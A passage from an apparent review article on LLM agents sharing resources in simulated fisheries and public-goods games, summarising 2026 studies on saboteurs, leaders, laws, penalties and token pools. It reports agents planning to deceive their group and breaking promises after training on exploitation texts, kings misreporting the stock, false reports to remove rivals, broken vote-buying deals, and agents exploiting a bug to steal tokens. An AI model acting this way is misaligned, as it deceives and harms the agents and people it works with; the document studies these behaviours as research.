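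The chat was also the newcomer's first chance to learn that the group had a limit, so it may have worked by informing the newcomer as much as by rebuking it. The newcomer's instructions did not prevent persuasion, since even a selfish agent needs a healthy lake, and the others could appeal to that. But a smaller stock would also have forced its catch down, and Piatti and colleagues did not test the newcomer in a group that could not talk. Conversation probably helped to correct the newcomer in the fishery, but how much it helped is unknown.

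### Strong and weak models on the same lake

Curvo and colleagues mixed models in the same group without telling any agent to be selfish. One group had four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent, and another had two DeepSeek-V3 agents and three GPT-4o-mini agents. When all the agents used the same model, DeepSeek-V3 kept the fishery going all year, while GPT-4o-mini emptied it in the first month. Every agent had the same payoffs and goal, so GPT-4o-mini's overfishing came from its poor reading of the rules.

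Curvo and colleagues conclude that strong models can lead weaker ones to behave like them. But the strong agents also help simply by catching less. If three GPT-4o-mini agents take their usual 20 tons each and two DeepSeek agents take 10 each, the catch is 80 tons and the lake recovers to 40. One restrained agent among four weak ones would still leave 10 tons. The strong agents' smaller first catch therefore keeps the lake from collapsing before the group can talk.

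The weak model can then get the information it lacks from conversation. GPT-4o-mini managed the lake perfectly when Piatti and colleagues gave it the sustainable amount in a hint, and a DeepSeek agent can provide a similar figure in the chat. In the transcript with Kate's proposal, Luke cut his catch from 20 tons to 10 as soon as the group named 10 tons. He could also have copied the other catches in the mayor's report. A control group that couldn't talk would have helped to rule this out.

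### A member trained on accounts of exploitation

The October 2026 paper *Social Priors* created a much more stubborn defector. It trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on thousands of invented news articles, research papers and forum threads about how people use AI assistants. People mostly used AI to help others in one set of documents and to exploit them in another. The researchers then put the resulting "prosocial" and "antisocial" models in the GovSim fishery with ordinary copies of Qwen3-32B.

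| Group | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months |
|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary agents | 5 of 5 | 12.0 |
| Four ordinary, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 |
| Four ordinary, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 |
| Five prosocial | 6 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Five antisocial | 0 of 15 | 1.1 |

Every agent had the same instruction to maximize its long-term income, so the antisocial agent's behaviour came from its training, not from a persona prompt or special payoffs. It took an average of 23.3 tons in the first month, while the others took 10. In every run, its private notes for that month included a plan to mislead the group. It broke 82 percent of its promises with the next catch.

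In one run, the antisocial agent, again called Luke, caught 30 tons in the first month and then agreed to a limit of 10. He privately planned to catch 12 tons in the second month because such a small excess could be "easily explained away". When the others objected, he said he had been making up for months when he had been too cautious, although his only earlier catch was the 30 tons. He made the same plan for the third month and assured the group that his overfishing was "unintentional and not a pattern". In the fourth month he took 15 of the last 30 tons, and the lake collapsed.

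Luke's excess was larger than it looked, because the first month's catches had cut the stock to 60 tons. An equal share of the sustainable limit was now 6 tons, and he planned to take 12. Like Kate, the group had set its quota for a full lake. If all five agents had caught the 10-ton quota, only 10 tons would have remained. The lake still held 30 tons in month four, so the honest agents must have caught less than the quota, which left more fish for Luke.

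He did not profit from this. If he caught what he planned, he got about 69 tons in total, whereas keeping to 10 tons a month in a healthy fishery would have brought him 120. Arguments about long-run income should have worked on an agent with that goal, but evidently they did not. He used the chat to make promises and excuses. There were no runs without chat for comparison, so we can't tell whether his excuses made the others slower to respond or whether the lake would have collapsed just as fast without them.

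Groups of five prosocial agents did worse than groups of ordinary agents, which shows that the training also did some general damage. The trained models sometimes wrote document-like text or gave answers in the wrong format, and extra training reduced these failures without eliminating them. This matters less for the groups with one replacement, because the prosocial agent had been through the same process and took exactly 10 tons in the first month. General damage therefore cannot explain why the antisocial agent took 23 tons.

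The researchers also trained a third model on texts about AI systems that misbehave. Of 15 groups with one such agent and four ordinary ones, 5 lasted the year. This agent rarely planned to deceive anyone and often described its catches as cooperative. Its groups may have done better because it was more honest, or because it took fewer fish.

### Friendly and hostile neighbours

A group can also fall apart because its members dislike one another. In August 2026, *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* tested this by adding statements about relationships to every agent's instructions. One prompt gave John an attitude score of 1 towards Kate, for kindness and affection, and −1 towards Jack, for hostility and resentment. Other versions described how much the agents trusted one another's statements or followed one another's proposals. Each prompt included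 an instruction to consider these relationships in every decision.

The payoffs stayed the same, so any new reason to overfish came from the prompt. The researchers combined GovSim's measures into one score with a maximum of 100. The table shows how many more points three-agent groups scored when all their relationships were positive than when all were negative.

| Model | Attitude | Trust | Influence |
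|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 68 | 39 | 78 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37 | 37 | 38 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 25 | 50 | −21 |

Ten of the twelve differences are clearly above zero. The other two, Qwen's results for attitude and influence, varied too much between runs to tell whether they are above or below zero.

Three agents that split the lake equally and emptied it in the first month would score about 17 points, assuming all their catches count as overuse. A gap of 81 points therefore covers almost the whole range from immediate collapse to perfect management. The hostile GPT-4.1 groups probably ruined the lake before they could talk. In the paper's example, agents with mixed relationships also overfished in the first month. Since every group could chat, the experiment does not show whether conversation could help a hostile group whose lake survived the first month.

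Friendly relationships raised scores much less than hostile ones lowered them. In five-agent groups, GPT-4.1 scored about the same with friendly relationships as with no mention of relationships. Llama gained substantially in several versions, while Qwen and GPT-4.1-mini gained in some and lost in others. Even stating that all relationships were neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons among three-agent groups. Some of the harm in the hostile groups may therefore come simply from drawing attention to relationships.

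The researchers also varied which pairs of agents had a stated relationship. When Llama agents had positive influence on one another, four relationships arranged in a chain raised the score by 41 points compared with no relationships, while four arranged in a tree raised it by 0.3 points. All five agents could still talk to one another in a shared group chat. Each arrangement had only five runs, so some of the difference between the chain and the tree may be noise.

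### Saboteurs and missing messages

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) tests what happens when agents really cannot hear one another. It returns to the four-player stag hunt with one-word messages, in which hunting stag succeeds only if all four agents do it. It also adds saboteurs, which always announce "stag" and then hunt hare. The table shows how often the other agents hunted stag in each of five rounds.

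| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saboteur | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One that defects half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |
| One saboteur | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two saboteurs | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |

The saboteur had no incentive to do this, since it gave up 10 points to get 3. The researchers had scripted its behaviour, so no message could have changed it. Its defection then spread to the others because an agent that expects even one member to hunt hare can expect to earn nothing from hunting stag.

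Qwen and Llama usually kept hunting stag anyway and earned 0.45 points a round, compared with 2.42 for Mixtral and DeepSeek, which usually switched to hare for good. Qwen and Llama mostly explained their choices by appealing to coordination. They mentioned betrayal in only 16 to 21 percent of their explanations, compared with around 90 percent for Mixtral and Claude Sonnet.

El Mir and colleagues describe these as two stable types of model, but GPT-4o does not fit neatly into either. It settled on hare in all 27 of its four-player trials with a saboteur, but in only 10 of 27 trials with five or six players.

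In a fishery, unlike in this game, one agent that takes a few extra tons does not cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint, so the others have less reason to stop holding back immediately. They also have more time to argue with the offender, although the honest agents in *Social Priors* gained little from doing so.

In groups without a saboteur, El Mir and colleagues limited which messages each agent could read. Only some agents knew about the limit. The table shows how often all four hunted stag.

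| Messages each agent could read | Agents knew | Agents did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' | 5% | 100% |
| One central agent's, which itself read all | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation failed because agents worried about what they could not see, not because they lacked the content of the missing messages. An agent that knows it hasn't heard from one of its partners may well doubt that all four will hunt stag. But when the researchers hid the limits, they also removed the number of players from the prompt. An agent that read two messages could then assume it was in a three-player game and had heard from everybody. The first row of the table suggests that the change in wording had its own effect, because success rose from 70 to 100 percent even though no messages were missing.

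A saboteur also did more damage when messages were restricted. The other agents hunted stag half the time when everyone could read every message, 28 percent of the time when all messages passed through an honest central agent, and 13 percent of the time when the saboteur was the central agent. An agent that controlled what the others heard in the fishery might do similar harm, but no one has tested this in GovSim.

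### Bosses and kings

In the experiments described so far, the member who differs has the same powers as everyone else. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gave one of four agents more power. The agents shared a pool worth $120, and whatever they left in it doubled after each round, up to $120. Each agent could normally take up to $30 a round, in multiples of $3. A "boss" had the same limit but chose after seeing what the other three took. A "king" also moved last and could take everything that remained. In a final version, the king announced the size of the pool before the others chose and could lie about it.

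The agents could not converse, so the king's announcement was the only message in the experiment. The prompts were neutral about greed and cooperation. The table gives the average number of rounds, out of 12, that the pool lasted for six of the eleven models.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
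| o3 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.0 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Groups with a more powerful member sometimes divided the resource unequally without destroying the pool. With GPT-5, the boss took more than an equal share of the sustainable limit in every round, but the workers usually kept within their own shares and the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

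The payoffs and the king's position created an incentive to defect, but a weaker one than the collapses suggest. In each round, an agent earned a third of what it took plus a quarter of what the whole group left. If the three peasants take $15 each in the last round and leave $75, the king earns $25 by taking it all and $18.75 by taking nothing.

In the first round, the same grab earns $25 and ends the game. If the king also takes $15, it earns $20 and the pool refills, which brings in $240 over 12 rounds. A king that can count on the peasants' restraint therefore earns more by waiting. In the runs Borah charts, GPT-4o and o3 took little until the final round and then took a large share. The kings that emptied the pool in the first round or two made a costly mistake, much like the early groups in GovSim.

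The word "king" might have led a model to act like a tyrant, so Borah checked by calling the agents A to D instead. GPT-4o-mini still emptied the pool almost immediately in all five of its runs, and GPT-4o still sustained it in all five of its own.

Borah also compares the kings' first-round choices with those of 19 people who played a similar game. The people took $18.16 on average, GPT-4o took $17.40 and GPT-4o-mini took $72.60. However, the human game lasted only one round, so people held back despite having good reason to take everything. The language model kings had a reason to hold back, because they could lose the eleven remaining rounds. Borah's figures for what the peasants left cannot be right. The figure for the human games is $13.41, which is less than the kings took, and three peasants who can take at most $30 each must leave at least $30.

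### A king who lies about the stock

When the kings could misreport the pool, they did so in 108 of 115 rounds. Kings running on five of the six models usually understated it, by an average of $17 for GPT-4o and $44 for o3. Crawford and Sobel's theory would predict this lie from someone who wants the others to be cautious, and peasants who understood the king's motive should have discounted it. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini and Llama almost never spotted a false announcement, even when they had the figures needed to check it. O4-mini spotted every one, but its groups still collapsed within a round or two.

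Understating the stock can protect the pool by making the peasants take less, but the king may then take what they left. When GPT-4o played the king, it took 48 percent of what the peasants left if it could lie and 30 percent if it could not. With o3, the king took 21 percent when it could lie and 42 percent when it could not, and the pool lasted slightly longer when it could lie. Each average comes from only five runs, so the improvement with o3 may be noise. Across all eleven models, letting the king lie made survival less likely, but most of the decline came from giving the king unlimited access to the pool.

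Borah's experiment had no chat, so it cannot show whether peasants could have persuaded a king to wait. They had a strong argument, since the king itself would earn far more by waiting. Chat would also have let the peasants compare the king's announcement with their own calculations.

### Groups of hundreds

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied groups of up to 256 agents. Because calling a language model for every decision would have been too expensive at that scale, they asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies and turn them into code, which then played the games. Half the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group. The players were anonymous, could not talk, and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

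In the shared-resource game, a restrained player takes half of its equal share of the stock, and an intensive player takes its full share. If everyone is restrained, a full stock recovers completely. One intensive player in a group of four doubles its harvest and cuts the next round's stock by 16 percent. In a group of 64, it still doubles its harvest but cuts the stock by less than 1 percent. Each member of a larger group therefore has a stronger reason to defect, even though the damage is just as great if everyone does.

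Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude, selfish or collective. After playing in random groups, users tended to copy others who had earned more. The table shows where this process settled. Welfare is scaled from 0, the worst possible total payoff, to 100, the best.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
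|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91 | 15 |
| Paying into a common fund | 40% | 11% | 65 | 4 |
| Preventing a disaster, which takes half the group | 18% | 9% | 57 | 23 |

The selfish strategies came from prompts and spread because of their payoffs. Small groups resist this spread better, partly because some of them happen to consist entirely of collective players. Those groups earn a lot, and other users copy their strategies. A random group of 64 almost never consists entirely of collective players.

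Large size alone did not make groups fail. Groups made up only of collective strategies from Claude or GPT managed the shared resource well at every size tested. Gemini's collective strategies did well in groups of four but reached only half of the possible welfare in groups of 64. The copying simulation included no groups larger than 64, and all the strategies came from small models using little reasoning.

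Willis and colleagues suggest communication as one possible remedy. In Balliet's review of experiments with people, talking helped larger groups more than smaller ones. Large groups of language model agents might benefit too, but a single chat like GovSim's would be hard to scale. Piatti and colleagues point out that each added agent must take into account everything the others do and say, which slows the simulation.

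## Agreements backed by votes, rules and penalties

Agents that share a fishery can agree on a quota, but in most simulations nothing makes them keep to it. Some researchers have strengthened these agreements with elected leaders, laws that the program enforces, or penalties. Groups with these institutions often do better than groups without them. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from enforcement, because almost no experiment tests talk and penalties both separately and together.

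### Elected leaders

Faulkner and colleagues tested whether elected leaders help eight agents keep a fishery with random regrowth alive for six months. In groups with elections, four of the eight agents are candidates. Each month, every candidate publishes a policy and the other four agents vote. All eight see the winner's policy before they choose their catches. Other groups have one appointed leader throughout or no leader.

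These are the results for GPT-4o when agents had instructions to be honest:

| Group | Runs that lasted six months | Average months | Total catch, in tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 0 of 10 | 1.9 | 118 |
| Elected leaders | 19 of 30 | 4.5 | 179 |
| Appointed leader, all types | 21 of 40 | 3.8 | 167 |
| Appointed prosocial leader | 9 of 10 | 5.8 | 221 |
| Appointed altruistic leader | 8 of 10 | 5.2 | 182 |
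| Appointed individualistic leader | 4 of 10 | 3.2 | 165 |
| Appointed competitive leader | 0 of 10 | 1.1 | 101 |

Across all the models and conditions they tested, groups with elected leaders lasted 128.6 percent longer than groups without leaders.

The groups with elections also included candidates with persona prompts, some of which told them to care about others. These candidates fished whether or not they won. Nine of ten runs lasted when the mix of candidates leaned altruistic, compared with five of ten for each of the other two mixes. Some of the benefit attributed to elections may therefore come from replacing ordinary agents with altruistic ones.

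The candidates' own restraint can't explain everything, though, because a group with an appointed leader seems to have had only one member with such a persona. Under a prosocial leader, the group caught about 38 tons a month, or 4.8 tons per agent, and the leader caught 4.9. The seven ordinary agents therefore averaged about the same catch as the leader, even though groups of only ordinary agents emptied the lake in about two months.

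A leader's policy also reaches the agents before their first harvest, whereas a leaderless group can't discuss anything until afterwards. All ten leaderless groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents emptied the lake in the first month. With elected leaders, 27 of 30 such groups lasted six months. The policies may have worked much like Piatti and colleagues' one-line hint, by giving the agents a lower figure before they first harvested. Showing leaderless groups a proposal from an ordinary member before the first harvest would test this.

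Voting helped groups avoid competitive leaders. But the average for appointed leaders is easy to beat, because it includes equal numbers of all four leader types, two of them self-interested. With GPT-4o, the difference between 19 of 30 and 21 of 40 could easily be chance, and groups given a prosocial leader did better than groups that voted.

The winning policy was still non-binding, since each agent chose its catch privately and faced no penalty for exceeding the quota. Only the leader saw the true catches, so an ordinary agent knew less about its neighbours than it would in GovSim, where the mayor announces everyone's catch. When the agents were allowed to deceive, the groups that leaned competitive survived in only one run out of ten, down from five, while the groups that leaned altruistic all survived.

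### Laws that the program carries out

In September 2026, Gregory Rehm of Meta published a version of GovSim in which agents can make binding rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, five agents fish for up to 12 rounds and write laws as short Python programs. A law can limit catches, fine agents, move fish between their accounts and a common treasury, or remove an agent from the group.

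After each harvest, the agents talk and can propose laws. The simulation runs each proposal on a copy of the fishery. If a proposal is invalid, the agent that proposed it gets up to two attempts to fix it. The agents then see a summary of the law and its immediate effects, and vote. If a majority approves it, the law runs again in every later round.

Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round. If it catches less, it draws on its savings, and if those run out it starves and leaves the game for good. Rehm tested three levels of scarcity:

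- In the standard condition, the lake can supply 50 units a round and the group needs 35.
- Under duress, the lake shrinks until it can supply only 32.5 units. The agents can all survive if they save enough fish in the early rounds, but they have nothing to spare.
- In the fatal condition, the lake shrinks until it can supply only 28 units. That is enough for four agents, so a group without other reserves must lose a member.

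Groups without laws could still talk. The table counts runs that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving, even if the group deliberately removed a member.

| Condition | Talk only | Talk and laws |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Duress | 2 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Fatal | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

The improvement in the standard condition is only suggestive. Its *p*-value is 0.035 on its own but 0.21 after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made. The average number of survivors rose from 3.1 to 4.0, while a measure of overfishing barely changed, from 20.8 to 19.8, so the laws may have helped partly by getting fish to agents that were running short, not only by reducing fishing.

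### Why groups rejected laws that removed members

The agents often proposed removing members but seldom voted for it. They made 2,171 proposals across the three conditions, of which 531 became law.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the victim named in the preview | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal that would take effect later, if at all | 4.5% | 7.1% |

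Rehm concludes that agents could draft the laws that would have saved the group but could not pass them. Self-interest explains only part of this. When a bill would remove two or more members, agents in the fatal condition voted for it 6 percent of the time if they were among those removed, and only 18 percent of the time if they were not.

Many of the bills were also bad. Of the 118 in the fatal condition that named their victims, 91 would have removed at least two members at once, although a well-managed lake could still feed four. A group that had already overfished might have needed to lose more, but rejecting a bill to remove three of five members is not obviously a mistake. In another version, one agent could pass laws without a vote, so every removal bill took effect. Only 6 of 40 groups then survived without starvation. (These dictators also passed slightly fewer laws than the voting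 groups did, which may have held them back.)

Rehm tested what voters were reacting to by taking one removal law from a run and changing when it would take effect. When the law removed an agent immediately and the preview named that agent, 8.3 percent of votes were in favour. This rose to 54.7 percent when the removal would happen in a later round, so that the preview showed no victim. Two thirds of those who voted on the deferred law mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most had not overlooked it.

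Support depended on both when the removal would happen and whether the victim was named. In a follow-up test, an immediate removal got 15 percent support when the preview described the victim only as "1 agent". Naming the future victim of a deferred removal reduced support by 38.6 percentage points if the victim was the voter, and by 5.5 points if it was another agent.

Adding one sentence to the ballot could change these votes even more. When the lake couldn't feed everyone and the proposed law would remove the voter itself, 34 percent voted yes. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91 percent, and a note telling the agent to follow its own interest cut it to 2.5 percent. This is better evidence than the transcript studies that wording changes a decision, because the rest of the ballot stayed the same. But the notes came from the experimenter, and an agent may give less weight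 to the same sentence from another agent competing for the fish.

Two changes helped groups in the fatal condition. With the models' built-in reasoning switched on, 11 of 40 groups survived without starvation, all of them by removing members. When the treasury began with 100 units of fish, 11 of 40 groups survived, ten of them with all five members. The smallest lake falls 7 units short of the group's needs each round, so this reserve could cover the shortfall for 14 rounds. Rehm did not run talk-only groups with reasoning switched on, so reasoning may have helped by making the agents fish more sensibly rather than by improving their laws.

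### Returning the fish

A group may also have to restrain a greedy newcomer. In *Restitution Over Deterrence*, one newcomer emptied a fishery within two or three rounds, and social pressure did not stop it. When the agents could vote to return an offender's catch to the lake immediately, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models, with eight runs each.

Expelling the outsider and returning the fish later both worked less well. Luke's 40-ton catch in GovSim may explain why. It left only 20 tons in the water, so even if the others expelled him after that harvest, the lake would recover to only 40 tons. If his catch were returned before the fish reproduced, the lake would fill up again.

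Returning the fish also benefits the voters, so they have no reason to let the offender off. They would have one if the penalty were to empty the lake. The offender also can't refuse the penalty.

However, a fishery can recover under this rule without the outsider learning restraint, because the program reverses the damage. To find out whether the penalty also deters overfishing, researchers would need to compare how much the outsider tries to take before and after its first penalty.

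Groups running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly restrained the outsider by talking to it. If the outsider ran on the same model as its neighbours, these models may have been better at persuading or easier to persuade.

### Reports that remove a member

A penalty that a single agent can trigger is easier for one bad agent to abuse than a majority vote to return fish. Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt tested such penalties in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (July 2026). Their fishery starts with 3,000 fish and has 4 to 20 agents, which can send public messages and see one another's past catches. A run has 15 rounds, and the agents talk before anyone fishes. They read rules, adapted from a United Nations code for responsible fishing, that call for sustainable catches and honest reporting.

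Any agent can report another for breaking the rules. In the simplest version, one report immediately removes the accused agent, which then earns nothing for the rest of the run. Another model judges whether the accused really broke a rule, but only for the researchers' records.

Half the agents in each group were good and half were bad. Some of the bad ones were copies of a Qwen model that Ye and Steinhardt had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to fishing. The others were prompted to win at all costs, and some of their prompts also encouraged them to misuse the reports.

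The trained bad agents broke the rules more often than the good agents did. In the fishery, though, most of the bad agents' reports were accurate, so the system removed bad agents faster than good ones. In two other settings, where agents competed for attention on social media or for users of a chatbot, the same models filed many false reports, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

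Ye and Steinhardt suggest that an agent gains by removing any competitor in those two settings, while in a fishery it gains by reporting the heaviest harvesters because they damage the stock. But removing a careful fisherman also leaves more fish for everyone else, so an agent can gain from false reports in a fishery too. Agents prompted to win at all costs filed far more false reports there than the trained agents did, even when the prompt didn't mention misusing reports.

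Ye and Steinhardt then designed versions that were harder to exploit. These score each agent's reliability over time and penalize repeated false reports more and more heavily. The best version wrongly removed good agents half as often as the simple one while catching the same share of bad agents. The rising penalties resemble the graduated penalties that Ostrom found in long-lived commons, except that here they apply to false accusers.

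All the fishery groups could talk, and the main results concern which agents the system removed. These results do not show whether reports conserved more fish than conversation alone would have.

### Votes, imitation and punishment

In the fisheries described so far, agents learn from the rules how the fish regrow. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did not explain this to agents. Each agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing, eats a fixed amount each round, and has to learn the effects by observing the results. A run ends when an agent's savings fall below zero and it starves, when the stock collapses, or after 50 rounds.

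Each agent proposes a rule in ordinary language, such as a limit on effort, and the group votes for one. The agents do not otherwise talk to each other. They see how well a few others have done, which lets them imitate the more successful ones. They can also give up some of their own payoff to punish another agent, and they decide for themselves whether that agent deserves it.

Gupta and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B with and without the vote and the imitation. They did not publish the average for the version with both, but their other averages imply that it was about 23 rounds.

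| | No imitation | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| **No vote** | 16.2 rounds | 17.6 rounds |
| **Vote** | 27.1 rounds | about 23 rounds |

Voting on a shared rule added about 11 rounds without imitation and 5 with it. Imitation added little, and it seems to have done some harm when combined with a vote. An agent that overfishes looks successful until the stock falls, so copying the richest neighbour can spread overfishing.

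The benefit of voting depended heavily on the model. With a vote and no imitation, groups running on GPT-4o lasted 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other two models.

The winning rule did not limit anyone's catch automatically, so these results suggest that a short written agreement can help without a discussion. But agents could punish one another in all four versions, and the rule may have worked partly because agents used it to decide whom to punish. Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off only in a separate simulation, where the agents followed fixed formulas instead of running on language models. Cooperation collapsed faster without punishment in that simulation, but the formulas also determined when agents punished, so this is weak evidence about what language models would do.

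### Reasoning models that free-ride

Penalties work only if someone uses them well. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts an experiment in which people choose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Seven agents play 15 rounds and cannot talk to each other. In each round, an agent picks a group and decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's common fund, which the program multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally among the members. In the group with sanctions, an agent can then spend one token to take three from another member or to give that member one.

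The people in the original experiment contributed 18.3 tokens, and by the end 93 percent of them had chosen the group with sanctions. The table shows the results for agents, with reasoning models in the last five rows. A free-rider is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
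| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation and may impair it. The results for the two o1 models support this, but o3-mini, the only model they tested at several levels of reasoning effort, contributed more on average when it reasoned more. At high effort, its groups also varied widely, with many high contributors and many free-riders.

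Punishment lowered earnings in those high-effort groups. Contributions of 12.6 tokens should have brought each agent about 47.5 tokens a round, but the agents earned 37, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. In Ostrom's experiments with people, fines did similar harm when participants could not talk. The models that cooperated best hardly punished at all and mostly gave rewards, so the table does not show that the threat of punishment kept them cooperating.

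Other evidence suggests that agents do not respond to sanctions as people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared a ten-round public goods game with and without a punishment stage. Punishment raised people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered agents' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. Some agents punished the most generous member in the first round, before anyone had a history to react to.

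Reasoning seems to have opposite effects in the public goods game and in Rehm's fishery, perhaps because the incentives differ. In the public goods game, an agent gets back less than a quarter of each token it contributes if all seven agents are in one group. It also can't build a reputation, because the names change every round. An agent that reasons well about its own earnings may therefore conclude that it should give nothing. In a fishery, an agent reasoning the same way can recognize that emptying the lake is a mistake.

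Reasoning is not the only cause of defection. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models consistently defected in social dilemmas played only once, with reasoning switched on or off.

### Separating talk from penalties

To measure what talk and penalties each contribute, an experiment needs four versions: neither, talk alone, penalties alone, and both. Seyedin and colleagues ran all of these except penalties alone in their public goods game.

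One of the five agents is the manager, which sees what everyone contributed. Each round it can use up to 10 tokens to punish other agents and another 10 to reward them. Each punishment token takes three tokens from another agent, so the manager can take away at most 30 per round. An agent gains 13.6 tokens by contributing nothing instead of its full 20, so the manager can deter two such agents but not three. Punishing also uses up the manager's own tokens.

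Seyedin and colleagues report that a manager who could punish raised Grok 3's contribution rate from 16 to 100 percent of rounds. But they compared silent groups without a manager to talking groups with one. Grok contributed in 95 percent of rounds with talk alone, so talk could account for nearly all of the increase. Qwen Plus contributed in 62 percent of rounds with talk alone and in 56 to 76 percent with talk and a manager, depending on how the group chose the manager. With so few runs, that range does not show that the manager helped.

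Groups of five different models allow a cleaner comparison, because their members could talk whether or not they had an elected manager. Removing the manager reduced cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every group that included Qwen, and by half a point in the one group that did not. Penalties therefore seem to raise cooperation beyond what talk alone achieves when a group contains a persistent defector, although the manager's rewards may also have contributed. Any contribution above zero counted as cooperation, so these figures do not show how much each agent gave.

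The elections led to a new kind of unenforceable promise, in which candidates privately offered rewards in exchange for votes. More models did this when the manager earned a salary. Of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could follow to the end, both sides kept only 18 percent, voters broke 39 percent and managers broke 33 percent. Managers who broke a deal seldom lost their position. Groups running on one model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48.

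The classic experiment by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner had all four versions. In *Behavior in Silico*, Dante rebuilt it with language model agents and reports that they reproduced its central results. The original is famous, so models have probably read about it, and the agents might match its results by imitating the original players. To help rule that out, researchers could change the payoffs so that fines alone should work and check whether the agents' behaviour changes too.

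## Agents sharing a resource in open-ended settings

In the fisheries and simple games, a program decides when agents harvest, when they talk and what they can do. Several projects in 2026 gave agents more freedom, and some had them share something they needed to work at all, such as computing time. Without being told to, some agents kept agreements to their own disadvantage, while others planned thefts or lied about how much they had left. Most of these projects did not include a comparison version in which agents couldn't talk, so they show what agents sometimes do when they can talk, but not how much talking changed their use of the resource.

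### A pool of tokens

The simplest case is one person's informal experiment, described in *The agents, they just want to talk* (snats, September 2026). The experimenter gave five GPT-5.6 agents a shared folder and a limited supply of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model produces. Writing used up an agent's tokens, but reading did not. The agents' only objective was to "live as long as possible". They were also instructed to watch the folder for tasks, but none arrived.

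The agents could take more tokens from a common pool, and they knew it would refill but not when. The article presents two sessions:

| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per agent at the start | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Tokens in the pool at the start | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Agents' names | Random strings of 64 characters | "agent-" and a number |
| Where they could write | Any file in the shared folder | One public file, with every message signed |
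| What they did | Raced for the pool, then left notes about cooperating | Emptied the pool, then stole from one another |

In the second session, agent-1 took 1,750 tokens from agent-3, nearly nine tenths of what each agent had started with. The tool for taking tokens from the pool also worked on other agents' budgets, a programming mistake that snats decided to leave in. The agents discovered this for themselves and used the public file to propose teaming up to drain the others' budgets. In a third session, mentioned in a footnote, one agent called the thefts "the transfer wars".

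In the first session, the pool refilled on a timer, with 1,000 tokens after the first minute and another 1,000 every five minutes. Emptying it did not reduce later refills, so the agents could agree on how to divide the tokens but had no sustainable limit to set. The article nevertheless describes this as a tragedy of the commons.

Writing a 100-token note also used 2 percent of an agent's starting budget in the first session and 5 percent in the second. An agent trying to last as long as possible therefore had a reason to write little, although the instructions invited agents to leave "observations, questions, or useful updates".

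Signed messages did not necessarily cause the thefts. Agents in the second session also started with much less to live on, and an agent could steal only by naming its victim, which short names and signatures made easier. Every session included notes, and three sessions are too few to show how often such agents cooperate or steal.

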